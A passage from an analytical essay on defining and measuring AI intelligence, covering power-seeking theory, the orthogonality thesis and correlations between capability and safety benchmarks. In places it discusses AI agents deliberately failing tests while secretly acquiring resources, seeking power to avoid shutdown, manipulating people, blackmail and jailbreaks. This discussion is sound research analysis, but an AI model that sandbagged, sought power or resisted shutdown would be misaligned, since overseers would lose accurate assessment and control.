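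Looking inside an agent may help. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) studies a language model moving toward a target on a grid. It compares the model's moves with the best possible ones and uses probes to decode the model's internal states. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the agent and the target, and the model's actions were broadly consistent with this map. As the model reasoned, its internal states shifted from representing the map toward representing the next move. The paper concludes that behavior alone isn't enough to characterize how agents represent and pursue their goals. The experimenters already knew where the target was, though, and it would be harder to find a goal that nobody had deliberately given the agent.

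### Scoring the pursuit of instrumental goals

Taylor herself suggests that an agent is intelligent to the extent that it tends to achieve convergent instrumental goals. A powerful paperclip machine and a powerful staple machine would both seek energy, and both might learn to harness the nuclear energy of stars. An examiner could compare how well they did this without knowing what either planned to make. The words "tends to" allow for bad luck, as Legg and Hutter's many environments do, since an agent with an excellent strategy may still be unlucky in any one environment.

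This would also give a sensible result for an agent that deceives its examiner. Taylor wants a measure that works for such an agent, because if we measure intelligence by accuracy on questions, a system that gives wrong answers on purpose counts as unintelligent. Under her definition, any computers and money it quietly acquired while failing the exam would count in its favor.

A commenter objected that the definition doesn't cover every kind of task. An agent that gets only one turn, for example to answer a single math question, has no chance to use any energy or money it acquires. Taylor replied that she was more interested in longer tasks, which matter more for the risks of AI. That focus is reasonable for studying those risks, but it means her proposal can't be a general definition of intelligence.

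Another commenter pointed out that agents may share few instrumental goals until they are very capable. A bee needs nectar and a cat needs mice, and neither can use what the other collects. Instrumental goals converge when agents can turn one resource into another, as people do with money. Taylor's measure is therefore better suited to comparing two superintelligent machines than to comparing a bee with a cat. It also needs weights, because if one agent gathers more energy and another more knowledge, we have to decide how much knowledge a unit of energy is worth.

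### Ability and resources

An agent can also end up with a lot of energy in a simpler way, by starting with it. A dull person who inherits a power station controls more energy than a brilliant prisoner. The forum post *"Intelligence" vs. other capabilities and resources* makes a similar objection to Legg and Hutter's informal definition. A billion dollars would vastly increase a person's ability to achieve goals in many environments without making them more intelligent. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay asked what distinguished optimization power from wealth and power, since these also help people achieve unlikely goals.

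A reply to the forum post defends Legg and Hutter by distinguishing the agent from the state of the world. Their measure puts the agent into one environment after another, and the agent brings only its way of choosing actions, not its money. The post's author answers that charisma and physical strength seem to belong to a person as much as intelligence does. In the formal framework, though, the body is part of the environment, so an algorithm can't be physically strong, but it can have built-in social skills, which count toward its Υ score. The author eventually accepts that the definition works given these assumptions, but notes that the informal version doesn't state them.

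The author also suggests a way to distinguish intelligence from resources like money and charisma when we can't move an agent from world to world. Intelligence helps an agent choose or develop plans as well as carry them out, while money and charisma mainly help it carry them out. The heir in the power station example, for instance, has plenty of means but may have no idea what to do with them.

Taylor's definition doesn't specify how to allow for an agent's starting resources, and different methods give different answers. Suppose one agent starts with 1,000 units of energy and ends with 1,100, while another starts with 10 and ends with 50. The first gained more energy, but the second multiplied its stock by five. Neither comparison is fair, because growth may be easier from a large base or from a small one. A fairer test would start both agents from the same position and repeat the comparison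 from many other positions. The result would be another average over environments, and somebody would have to choose the weights.

### Power belongs to a position

Turner and colleagues give a precise account of what a position is worth in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. They define the power of a state s as

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over goals of [V\*(s) − R(s)]

V\*(s) is the greatest total reward an agent could collect starting from s under a given goal, with later rewards discounted by the factor γ. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for starting in s, because the agent has no control over it. The factor in front turns the total into an average per round.

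Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A dead end has a power of 0.5, because an agent there has to accept that state's reward. A state that lets the agent settle in the better of two places has a power of up to 2/3, and a choice among three raises this to 3/4. Similarly, the same perfect and willing agent in the wire factory averages different scores depending on its options: 1 with all its equipment working, about 0.83 if it can make only paperclips or staples, and 0.5 if it can make only scrap.

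A billion dollars gives its owner more options and therefore more power in this sense. But V\* assumes perfect play, so by this definition an heir and a genius in the same situation have exactly the same power. Turner and colleagues point out that the definition also oddly implies that you have the power to win the lottery, because some sequence of actions would lead you to buy a winning ticket.

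A second version of the measure therefore replaces perfect play with the policy the agent would adopt for each goal. In the paper's example, five final states are reachable from the starting point, but two of them can each be reached only by a single action among an astronomical number of others. An agent that knows nothing acts at random whatever its goal, and with the same random rewards it scores 0.5. Once it has learned to reach the three easy states, it scores 0.75. If it could find all five, it would score about 0.83. The starting point stays the same throughout, so the whole improvement is due to the agent.

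This version separates ability from resources, since we can compare different agents in the same position or the same agent in different positions. But it doesn't separate ability from willingness, because it assumes that the agent adopts each goal we give it. The paperclip machine would follow the same policy every time, so with these random rewards it would score 0.5, the same as the agent that knows nothing.

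We could combine the original definition with Taylor's idea by letting each agent pursue its own goal from the same starting point and measuring how much power its position gains. The goals in the formula would then be hypothetical, so the agent wouldn't have to accept any of them. Turner and colleagues provide some support for this by proving that in environments with certain symmetries, including many where an agent can be shut down, keeping options open is the best policy for most goals.

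However, gaining power isn't always the intelligent choice. In another of their examples, one road leads to a place with a power of 3/4 and another to a place with a power of 2/3. The less powerful place offers fewer final destinations but a more direct route to them, and the road to it is the best choice for two thirds of goals. A test based on power would therefore give most agents a lower score for making the best choice.

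How much power a position has also depends on how we weight the goals. If the only goal with any weight is to be shut down, being shut down is the most powerful position.

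## What goal-averaging implies about intelligence and values

The orthogonality thesis holds that a highly intelligent agent could want almost anything. The usual example is a machine that wants only to make paperclips. Goal-averaged measures seem to offer a quick proof of the thesis. If an agent's intelligence is its average success at whatever goals an examiner assigns, its current goal can't make it any more or less intelligent. Whether this proof works depends on exactly what the examiner scores.

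### Bostrom's thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He claims that intelligence at almost any level "could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal", such as counting the grains of sand on a beach or calculating digits of pi forever. A *final goal* is something an agent pursues for its own sake. He pictures intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph, where almost every point is a logically possible agent.

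Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Many philosophers expect more than this from a rational agent. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. Parfit considered this irrational. Bostrom doesn't need to agree or disagree, because the man could still be a brilliant planner.

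The exceptions are fairly minor. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid and could modify itself might not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom's thesis is about which combinations are possible, not which are likely. Muggsy Bogues played 14 seasons in the NBA at 1.60 meters tall, so a short man can be a professional basketball player, but height still greatly affects who becomes one. Bostrom notes that his thesis doesn't imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligent machine a goal of our choice. He also thinks that simple goals like counting sand would be easier to build into a machine than human values. That claim bears on likelihood, but it needs its own evidence.

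*a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes writers on AI risk for defending the claim that hostile AI is possible and then arguing as if they had shown it was likely. The same mistake can also make people too optimistic. The Decoder quotes Yann LeCun as saying that being intelligent and wanting to dominate are "two different things". He is right that one doesn't logically require the other, but that doesn't tell us how often they will go together. An agent with no desire to dominate could also seek power as a means to some other goal.

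### The argument from averaging

The quick proof has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent's intelligence is its average success at the goals an examiner might assign.
2. Replacing the agent's current goal doesn't change that average.
3. Therefore, any level of intelligence can go with any goal.

Suppose a machine consists of a planner M and a slot for a goal, and call it M(g) when the slot contains goal g. The examiner tries every goal in turn and calculates

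S(M) = Σ w(g) · V(M(g), g)

where w(g) is the weight of the goal and V is the machine's success at it. The sum already covers every goal, so the score depends only on the planner. It makes no difference which goal is in the slot when the test is over, just as a taxi driver's average speed over every route in a city doesn't depend on where the current passenger is going.

For a machine built like this, the second premise is true and the conclusion follows almost by definition. Armstrong defends the thesis in *General purpose intelligence* and agrees that it is "trivially true" of an AI whose programmers supply its utility function, because they could supply a different one. The only limits are that the machine must be able to store the goal and its planner must be able to use it.

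But this proves less than it seems to, because an agent's average doesn't show how good it is at the goal it actually has. The agent that scored 0.9 at chess and 0.2 at mazes averages 0.55 whichever it wants to do, but if it wants to solve mazes, it will be bad at getting what it wants. People who worry about a paperclip machine worry that it would be very good at making paperclips. A high average doesn't guarantee that, so they also have to assume that ability at most goals carries over to making paperclips.

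The first premise is a definition that Bostrom doesn't use, since his "skill" involves no weights or sum. An average over assigned goals also depends on whether the agent is willing to accept them, as the paperclip machine showed. The goal slot removes that problem by making the machine accept any goal, so the proof covers only machines with a goal slot.

### Scoring the whole agent

Legg and Hutter's measure scores an agent's policy by the reward it collects, and that policy reflects whatever the agent already wants. Scoring a planner with an interchangeable goal would give a very different result.

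An agent with the highest possible Υ must always act as a reward maximizer would. Suppose it gave up some expected reward to make a paperclip in a situation that it might actually reach. A second agent could behave identically up to that point and then maximize reward. The second agent would have a higher Υ, so the first agent's score could not have been the highest possible. The orthogonality thesis is therefore false at the maximum, although an agent with the top score could also want something else if this never reduced its expected reward.

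Agents that score just below the maximum can behave in far more varied ways than agents that reach it. For example, an agent that copied AIXI for long enough and then made paperclips forever would score almost as high as AIXI.

For some goals, however, the thesis fails even at scores well below the maximum. Leike and Hutter describe an agent that minimizes reward, AIXI's "twin sister", which is as skilled as AIXI but has the lowest possible score. In the Two Coins Game with bent coins, if two players have both learned how the coins behave, the one who wants to win will guess "two" and earn 64 cents a round, while the one who wants to lose will guess "none" and earn 4 cents. Guessing at random earns about 33 cents. An agent that wants to avoid reward generally gets a lower Υ as it becomes more skilled, so it can score high only if it is incompetent.

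Most people would say that the player who loses on purpose is as intelligent as the one who wins, and that seems right. They are thinking of intelligence as a skill that an agent can use to pursue any goal. This is Bostrom's concept, and Υ doesn't measure it.

### Müller and Cannon's objection

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that "intelligence" changes its meaning within the standard case for AI risk. The case combines the orthogonality thesis with the claim that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. They accept both claims, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. A machine that people couldn't control would need *general* intelligence, like a human's but greater. The orthogonality thesis is about *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find means to a given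 goal, and they cite Legg and Hutter's definition as an example of it.

Müller and Cannon think the difference matters because people with general intelligence can reflect on their goals and change them. They imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, the Go program. According to the usual story about AI risk, it could work out that bribing its opponent might help it win, and that it can't win if someone turns it off. But in that story it would never conclude that keeping a promise is better than breaking it. They find this line arbitrary, and ask why a machine that can reason about the world beyond the board can't also reflect on its goal.

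Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that a machine can question its goal but will rarely change it as a result. To decide whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal than making paperclips, a paperclip machine needs a standard for "better". Its goal is still to make paperclips while it decides, so it compares the goals by how many paperclips each would lead to, and its current goal will nearly always lead to the most. It might switch if a more powerful AI threatened to destroy its paperclips unless it did, and offered it 10¹⁷ paperclips in return, but it would still be switching for the sake of paperclips.

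Häggström also distinguishes between being able to consider a claim and accepting it. Greater intelligence, for example, makes an agent less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "better for winning at Go", a Go machine that rejects the claim about promises is not making a mistake.

Averaging over goals supports Häggström's view that one concept of intelligence is enough for both claims. A broad enough average includes tasks such as writing a good moral argument, finding contradictions in somebody's aims, and predicting how an ethics committee will vote. An agent needs general abilities to do well at all of these, but it is using them for goals that somebody assigned, so it could be excellent at ethics when asked and ignore it otherwise.

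The reply is weaker if there are objective moral facts and nobody can fully understand them without being moved to act on them. Bostrom answers that an agent could be a perfect planner but lack whatever faculty it takes to understand these facts. That works for his definition of intelligence, but if intelligence is a broad average, lacking the faculty could lower the agent's score. If tasks that require full moral understanding had 5% of the weight, an agent without it could score no more than 0.95, and only agents with good values could score higher. An agent might get around this by predicting what a wise person would say, without understanding why. Häggström accepts that moral realism, the view that objective moral facts exist, leaves some of these questions unsettled.

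### Goals that make an agent more or less intelligent

Taylor would measure intelligence by how well an agent tends to achieve convergent instrumental goals, but points out that some final goals, such as extremely impatient ones, get in the way of these. Suppose an agent can use one unit of energy now or invest it and have three units two rounds later. If it values everything half as much for each round of delay, the three units are worth only 0.75 to it now, so it uses the one unit immediately. If it discounts by only 5% a round, they are worth about 2.7, so it invests. The patient agent will end up with much more energy and a higher score on Taylor's measure. An agent that wants to die as soon as possible would do even worse than the impatient one.

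On Bostrom's definition, the impatient agent needn't be any less intelligent, because it correctly worked out which choice was better by its own standards. Taylor's measure counts what an agent accumulates, so it favors goals that make accumulation worthwhile, up to a point. She notes that an extremely patient agent might waste its resources on unlikely schemes to prevent the heat death of the universe.

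Other goals may raise an agent's intelligence. Taylor imagines agents that believe in Newton's physics and never learn otherwise. An agent that likes building varied and interesting arrangements of matter might stumble on a working quantum computer, which could help it create more intelligent machines. An agent that only wants identical cubes would probably never find one. Taylor admits the example is odd because it relies on the agents never correcting their physics, but curious people also tend to learn things they weren't looking for.

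In this example, the goal affects which skills the agent is likely to acquire. An intelligent cube-builder is still possible, since someone else could build one and supply it with quantum computers. But if curiosity helps agents become intelligent, we should expect intelligent agents to be curious more often than by chance. Taylor suspects it would be hard to find a design in which no goal gives an agent this kind of advantage.

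### Armstrong's defense

Armstrong concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally, because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence. He excludes these, along with goals so complicated that merely checking them would cripple the agent. He claims only that highly intelligent agents with almost any other final goal can exist, not that an agent could move freely from one combination of intelligence and goal to another.

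His first argument uses AIXI, which would pursue any measurable goal extremely well if we paired that goal with a reward signal, such as one point per paperclip. However, AIXI maximizes the reward itself, so if it could get the points by tampering with the signal, it would have no further reason to make paperclips. The argument therefore shows that a superb planner could work toward almost any measurable goal as long as it couldn't tamper with its reward, which isn't quite the same as having that goal as its final one. A version of AIXI with a utility function in place of rewards would be a better example.

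A harder problem is that many systems, such as Armstrong's examples of neural networks and people, don't have a separate goal to replace. For some of them, it may not even be clear what the goal is. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) describes a study by Zaman and colleagues that tested how often six language models manipulated people in six environments. The models that manipulated most in one environment weren't consistently the ones that manipulated most in another. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.055, and Zaman and colleagues concluded that the models had no stable tendency to manipulate. The study covered only six models, and a tendency to manipulate isn't the same as a final goal. But if the goal a model seems to pursue changes with its environment, we may not be able to place the model on the goal axis of Bostrom's graph.

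Armstrong tries to show that we could still build intelligent systems with almost any goal, even out of parts like these. He points out that people will do nearly anything at gunpoint, and that the gun doesn't make them less intelligent. So we could combine an AI that values its own survival with a simple program that monitors progress toward some goal and threatens to erase the AI if it makes too little. The program only has to recognize progress, not know how to achieve it.

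His argument from oracles is more convincing. An *oracle* is a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the world, including what would happen if someone took a certain action. A less intelligent AI that wanted paperclips could ask the oracle about each of its options and choose the one that led to the most paperclips. Together, the two would be a superintelligent paperclip maker. Anyone who denies the thesis therefore has to deny that such an oracle could exist, even though any superintelligent agent must be able to predict the results of its own actions. The oracle doesn't need a goal of its own for the argument to work, but it does have to answer honestly, and an oracle with its own aims could mislead the other AI.

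Armstrong considers two ways the thesis might fail for machines that people could build. Superintelligent machines might all end up with one of a small set of goals, or they might merely be unable to have some large categories of goals. He thinks the first is very unlikely, because it would have to happen even when the designers expected it and did everything they could to prevent it. He admits that his case against the second is weaker, and he doesn't claim to have proved the thesis for machines that people could build.

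### What a correlation can show

Researchers can check whether more capable AI models also behave better. The answer matters for AI safety, but it can't settle whether Bostrom is right. Suppose that of 100 models, 45 are strong and safe, 45 are weak and unsafe, five are strong and unsafe, and five are weak and safe. The correlation between strength and safety is 0.8, and a randomly chosen strong model has a 90% chance of being safe. But all four combinations exist, so all four are possible.

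Even a perfect correlation between capability and safety would show only that nobody had built models with other combinations of the two yet. It would become evidence about what is possible if skilled teams had tried hard to build such models and kept failing. A correlation also applies only to the group of models measured. If developers put more effort into the safety of their strongest models, capability and safety will rise together, but the correlation could disappear if developers changed their priorities.

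### Do more capable models behave better?

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) carried out an early large comparison of models' capability and safety rankings in *Safetywashing*. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score, a weighted combination of its results on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. They chose the weights to capture as much of the variation between models as possible, about 71%. They then correlated the models' capability rankings with their rankings on various safety tests, where 1 would mean identical rankings and −1 opposite ones.

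| Test | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing what is right or wrong in everyday situations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not relying on stereotypes when information is missing | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text adventure games | −0.50 |
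| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −0.67 |

The first three correlations are higher than 0.68, the average correlation between two capability tests. Ren and colleagues warn that developers could present ordinary capability improvements as progress on safety, a practice they call "safetywashing".

Ren and colleagues suggest that the tests may differ because some measure moral knowledge and others measure how a model tends to behave. An intelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips could get full marks on ETHICS, because the test is just another assigned task. The correlation of 0.82 between capability and ETHICS scores is therefore poor evidence that more capable models have better values. On the two tests of behavior, MACHIAVELLI and Sycophancy, the more capable models of 2024 did worse. Ren and colleagues caution that the distinction won't always predict which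 test scores correlate with capability, so researchers should check each test.

More recent studies of behavior have found mostly weak relationships between ability and safety. *PropensityBench* (2025) scored models on their tendency to act unsafely in areas such as cybersecurity. The correlation between safety and a popular rating of general ability was about 0.10. Gemini 2.5 Pro was near the top for ability and among the worst for safety, while Claude 4 Sonnet was much safer than most models with higher ability ratings.

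*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured capability with two exams, one covering many subjects and the other graduate-level science. Among models released in 2024 and 2025, capability had a correlation of 0.60 with success at simulated retail tasks. Its correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios was −0.44 across 21 models. In an expanded group of 40 models, it was −0.16, but the uncertainty was too great to tell whether the relationship had really weakened. The correlation between capability and resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, was 0.08 at first and 0.34 in the larger group.

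Small samples can be very misleading here. Wang and colleagues first looked at seven models and found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety tests, which suggested that models had to trade one kind of safety for another. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

The same caution applies to *ELBench* (2026), a test of models for education, which reports a correlation of −0.35 between safety and general capability. With only nine models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.8 to 0.4.

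*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten leading models in ten languages. Across the 100 combinations, attacks succeeded less often where a model did better on a knowledge exam, with a correlation of −0.47. After the researchers subtracted each model's average and each language's average, the correlation shrank to −0.03. So models weren't noticeably safer in the languages where they did unusually well on the exam. But subtracting the averages removes the overall differences between models, so this result can't show whether more capable models are safer in general.

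### What the safety tests measure

All these correlations depend on what the safety tests measure. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that pairs of tests for the same kind of safety often ranked the models quite differently. BBQ-accuracy, which is supposed to measure bias, correlated more closely with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias, yet it is often the only bias result that companies report for new models.

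The choice of scoring rule can also create or remove a correlation. In R-Judge, one of the tests that Wang and colleagues examined, a model reads records of what AI agents did and decides which are unsafe. The headline score correlated at 0.76 with results on the general exam, but the share of harmless records that a model correctly identified as harmless correlated at only 0.16. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would get a headline score of 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models got.

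Incompetence can also look like safety. AgentHarm gives models harmful tasks and scores them as safer the less of each task they complete, whether they refuse or fail. Of the 18 models that Wang and colleagues compared, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with the second-lowest science score, got the best safety score. A weak model with bad intentions could do well on this test, so the results may make capable models look less safe by comparison.

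Models of similar capability can still get very different safety scores. Claude 3 Haiku and Mixtral 8x22B both scored about 33% on the science exam, but their AgentHarm safety scores were 0.81 and 0.24. Wang and colleagues estimated that, after adjusting for capability, the developer accounted for about a third of the remaining variation in avoiding blackmail and leaks, and more than half of it in resisting jailbreaks. However, the study included only a few models from each developer, and the exams may have missed other differences in ability. If the pattern holds up, a model's developer would predict its behavior better than its exam results would.

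## Whether abilities rise together across tasks

Changing the weights reversed the ranking of agents A and B because A was better at chess and B was better at mazes. If the systems that did best at chess usually did best at mazes too, changing the weights would rarely change a ranking. The arbitrary choice of weights therefore matters less when scores on different tasks correlate strongly across the systems we want to compare.

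### How far weights can move a ranking

We standardize each task's scores to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 across the whole group of systems. If every pair of tasks has a correlation of at least r, where r is zero or more, then any two weighted averages of the scores also have a correlation of at least r, provided no weight is negative.

To prove this, let u and v be two sets of weights, each adding up to 1, and let rᵢⱼ be the correlation between tasks i and j (which is 1 when i and j are the same task):

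Covariance of the two averages = Σ uᵢvⱼrᵢⱼ ≥ r · Σ uᵢvⱼ = r

Variance of the first average = Σ uᵢuⱼrᵢⱼ ≤ Σ uᵢuⱼ = 1, and likewise for the second

A correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the variances. Here the covariance is at least r and the square root is at most 1, so the correlation is at least r. The same bound holds for raw scores, because standardizing a task only multiplies its weight by a positive number.

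Suppose scores on chess and mazes have a correlation of 0.8. The guarantee then means that any two weightings correlate at 0.8 or higher, and the correlation is exactly 0.8 only if one examiner counts only chess and the other counts only mazes. Less extreme weightings agree much more closely. For example, weighting the two tasks equally and weighting chess three times as heavily as mazes produce scores that correlate at 0.99. If ten tasks all correlate with one another at 0.8, the average of the first five correlates at 0.95 with the average of the last five, even though the two averages have no task in common.

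Two strongly correlated averages can still rank a particular pair of systems in opposite orders. If scores follow a bell curve, this happens for roughly one pair in ten when the correlation is 0.95, and about one pair in five when it is 0.8. Most of these pairs have similar scores, as the leading models often do.

The guarantee also depends on the lowest correlation on the list. A single task unrelated to the others reduces r to zero, and one that correlates negatively with them removes the guarantee altogether. In 2024, for example, avoiding harm in text adventures correlated negatively with capability.

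### The general factor in people

The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look quite different. He proposed that a single variable, *g* or general intelligence, explains this pattern. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reviews the evidence before applying the same methods to AI.

Researchers usually look for a general factor by calculating the first principal component, the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between people. In human testing, it typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation. If every pair of k tests has the same correlation r, the share is r + (1 − r)/k, so ten tests that all correlate at 0.5 would give 55%.

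The general factor, *g*, is a useful summary. Different sets of tests, built independently, give factors that correlate above 0.95, and *g* predicts education, job performance and health. But it doesn't show that a single ability causes all of a person's scores. Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that overlap in the abilities tests draw on could produce the same pattern. Suppose the mind has 100 small, unrelated abilities, and each test draws on a random 50 of them. Any two tests then share about 25 abilities and correlate at about 0.5. Ten such tests would produce a general factor as strong as the human one, even though no one in this example has a general ability. In other theories, abilities help one another develop, so they become correlated over time.

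A general factor also doesn't show that people are good at everything. Armstrong, who defended the orthogonality thesis, calls *g* a misnomer in his forum post *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, because it means only that various human abilities are correlated. If everyone scored 50 points lower on one test, people would be much worse at it, but no correlation would change.

Armstrong adds that people would be hopeless at predicting what a random complicated program would do, and would probably score very low on the scale used to construct AIXI. The claim about prediction is surely right, though a commenter objects that nothing with limited computing power could predict such programs either. The low score is less certain, because Legg and Hutter's measure gives most of its weight to simple environments, and Legg and Hutter expect people to do well in very simple ones.

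Armstrong also questions whether the most powerful AI would need to be general. He imagines three machines that take equal effort to build, with social, spatial and scientific abilities of (10, 10, 10), (20, 20, 5) and (100, 5, 5). If a machine's power is the product of its abilities, their powers are 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500, so the most specialized machine is the best one to build. The numbers are invented, but they show why we can't assume that AI systems' abilities will be correlated just because people's are.

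### The general factor in AI systems

So far, language models' abilities have been strongly correlated. An early study by Ilić and Gignac, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), found a general factor that accounted for 66% of the variation in test scores. They declined to call it artificial general intelligence, partly because their tests were too similar and true general intelligence should extend to spatial tasks. Another 2023 study, by Burnell and colleagues, found three factors across 29 models and 27 tasks.

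Researchers have since repeated the exercise with newer models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analyzed results published by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. *One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) used a July 2026 snapshot of the same firm's results, which included tests of paid professional work. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) instead gave models text versions of psychologists' tests of memory, attention and social reasoning.

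| Study | Sample | Variation explained by the first dimension | After adjusting for size or date |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* | 591 models, 12 tests | 66% | |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 tests | 90% | 77% (date) |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 models, 10 tests | 75% | |
| Hou and colleagues | 54 open-weight models, 13 tests | 39% | 27% (size) |
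| Zhu | 96 model configurations, 12 tests | 79% | |

These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the studies used different methods and because using fewer tests inflates the figure. Even if five tests were unrelated, the first component would explain 20% of the variation. We can correct for the number of tests by calculating the highest average correlation consistent with each result. If the first component explains a share p of the variation in k tests, this maximum is (kp − 1)/(k − 1). It is 0.88 for Krakauer's tests but only 0.34 for the psychological tests that Hou and colleagues used. An examiner who averaged the psychological tests would have to choose the weights much more carefully.

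How many factors researchers find depends heavily on their rule for counting them. The Zhu and Haznitrama studies kept only factors larger than random data would produce, and each found one. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) tested 60 models on 44 tasks and kept enough factors to explain 85% of the variation, which took eight, including long-document comprehension and exact adherence to facts. These results don't contradict each other, because a general factor can exist alongside several narrower ones.

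*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by the research group Epoch AI, examines what the general factor leaves out. The first component captures about half of the variation in a large collection of benchmark scores, and all its main weights are positive. The second component gives high scores to models that are good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. A colleague recognized this pattern as a description of Claude, Anthropic's model. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

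This second component was only borderline significant, and Epoch AI filled in missing scores by copying from similar models, which could affect the pattern. But the pattern fits what Anthropic was known to be working on. A designer who gives more weight to agentic tasks than to mathematics will tend to favor Anthropic by moving Claude up the ranking, at least among the 2024 and 2025 models in this sample.

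In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) doubt that a single property called intelligence explains models' scores. They point out that models rank differently on the ARC-AGI puzzles than on LMArena, a site where people vote for the answers they prefer. This evidence isn't decisive, because two tests can rank models differently even if there is a strong general factor. They also make a more useful conceptual point, that we can average a system's performance over many tasks without assuming that one underlying ability produces it. A goal-averaged measure is therefore well defined even without a general factor, which would only make the choice of weights less important.

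### The top of the ranking

Even a strong general factor may not settle which model is best. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard for open models. They estimated each model's position on the general factor, adjusting for influences such as who submitted it, and ranked the models again. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.86 with the old one, but only one of the roughly 40 models in the top 1% stayed there.

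If scores followed a bell curve, a rank correlation of 0.86 would leave about half of those models in the top 1%. The correlation alone therefore can't explain the result near the top. One plausible explanation is that developers had tuned their models to the leaderboard's tests. Of the models in the bottom 1%, 64% stayed there.

Commenters on Armstrong's post discuss a similar pattern in sports. One argues that people must have a general "sports quotient", since someone who weighs 150 pounds will beat someone who weighs 500 at tennis, running, soccer and most other sports. Another replies that Olympic athletes have a wide range of body types. Both are right, because a quality that separates fit people from unfit people may not distinguish a champion gymnast from a champion rower.

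### Why scores might rise together anyway

Most of these studies compare old, small models with new, large ones, which can create a correlation by itself. Suppose half of the models are old and average 20 points on each of two tests, and the other half are new and average 80. Within each group, scores vary by about 10 points and are uncorrelated between the two tests. Across all the models, the tests still have a correlation of 0.9, but it doesn't help someone choose between two new models.

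Part of the correlation between tasks comes from model size. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) found that the average correlation across 19 reasoning and language tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after controlling for the number of parameters, the adjustable values in a model. Controlling for size had a similar effect in the study by Hou and colleagues, where the first component shrank from 39% to 27%.

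Companies often don't publish the size of their leading models, so Zhu adjusted for release date instead. This lowered the first factor's share of the variation the tests have in common from 74.5% to 59.6%. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for the change from a rise of 5 percentage points to a fall of 33. Krakauer got a similar result with far fewer models, and all the correlations remained positive.

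As Zhu notes, newer models really are better, so a comparison between models from 2023 and 2026 should include the date trend. The smaller, date-adjusted figure is the relevant one for someone choosing between models released in the same month.

Krakauer also suggests that the general factor has weakened as models have become more specialized. On four tests, it explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024 onward. The second group has only four models, so one unusual model could account for much of the difference. Krakauer acknowledges that the sample is too small to confirm a second factor.

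Shared training data could have the same effect as the overlapping abilities in Thomson's theory. Nearly all language models learn from large amounts of internet text, and a model trained on more of it may do better on history, law and chemistry without having any single skill that applies to all three. Hardy and colleagues also warn that many entries on their leaderboard are modified versions or mixtures of a few base models, so 4,000 entries provide much less evidence than 4,000 independent systems would.

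The choice of tests also matters, because developers work to improve their scores on the benchmarks people watch. Epoch AI describes two worlds in which those scores would rise together. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but developers invest in all of them because customers want them all. Epoch AI considers the Claude pattern slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's investment in agentic coding didn't make its models exceptional at mathematics.

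If the correlations between abilities are deep, a high score on current tests is good evidence about future tasks, but if they are contingent, it is good evidence only about tasks that developers have chosen to work on. Testing an unusual skill that no developer had trained for could help us find out which is true, but outsiders can't be sure which skills are unusual because they don't know what is in the training data.

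These studies also leave out tests on which every model scores zero or every model gets full marks, because there is no variation to correlate. The remaining benchmarks are those on which current models differ, and the clearest difference between the models is often overall progress. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks in its collection, with 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for those in different categories. It warns that correlations tend to be higher for benchmarks covering a long span of release dates. One of them includes models from 2019 to 2025, and models that far apart would rank in the same order on almost any test.

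### Uneven abilities

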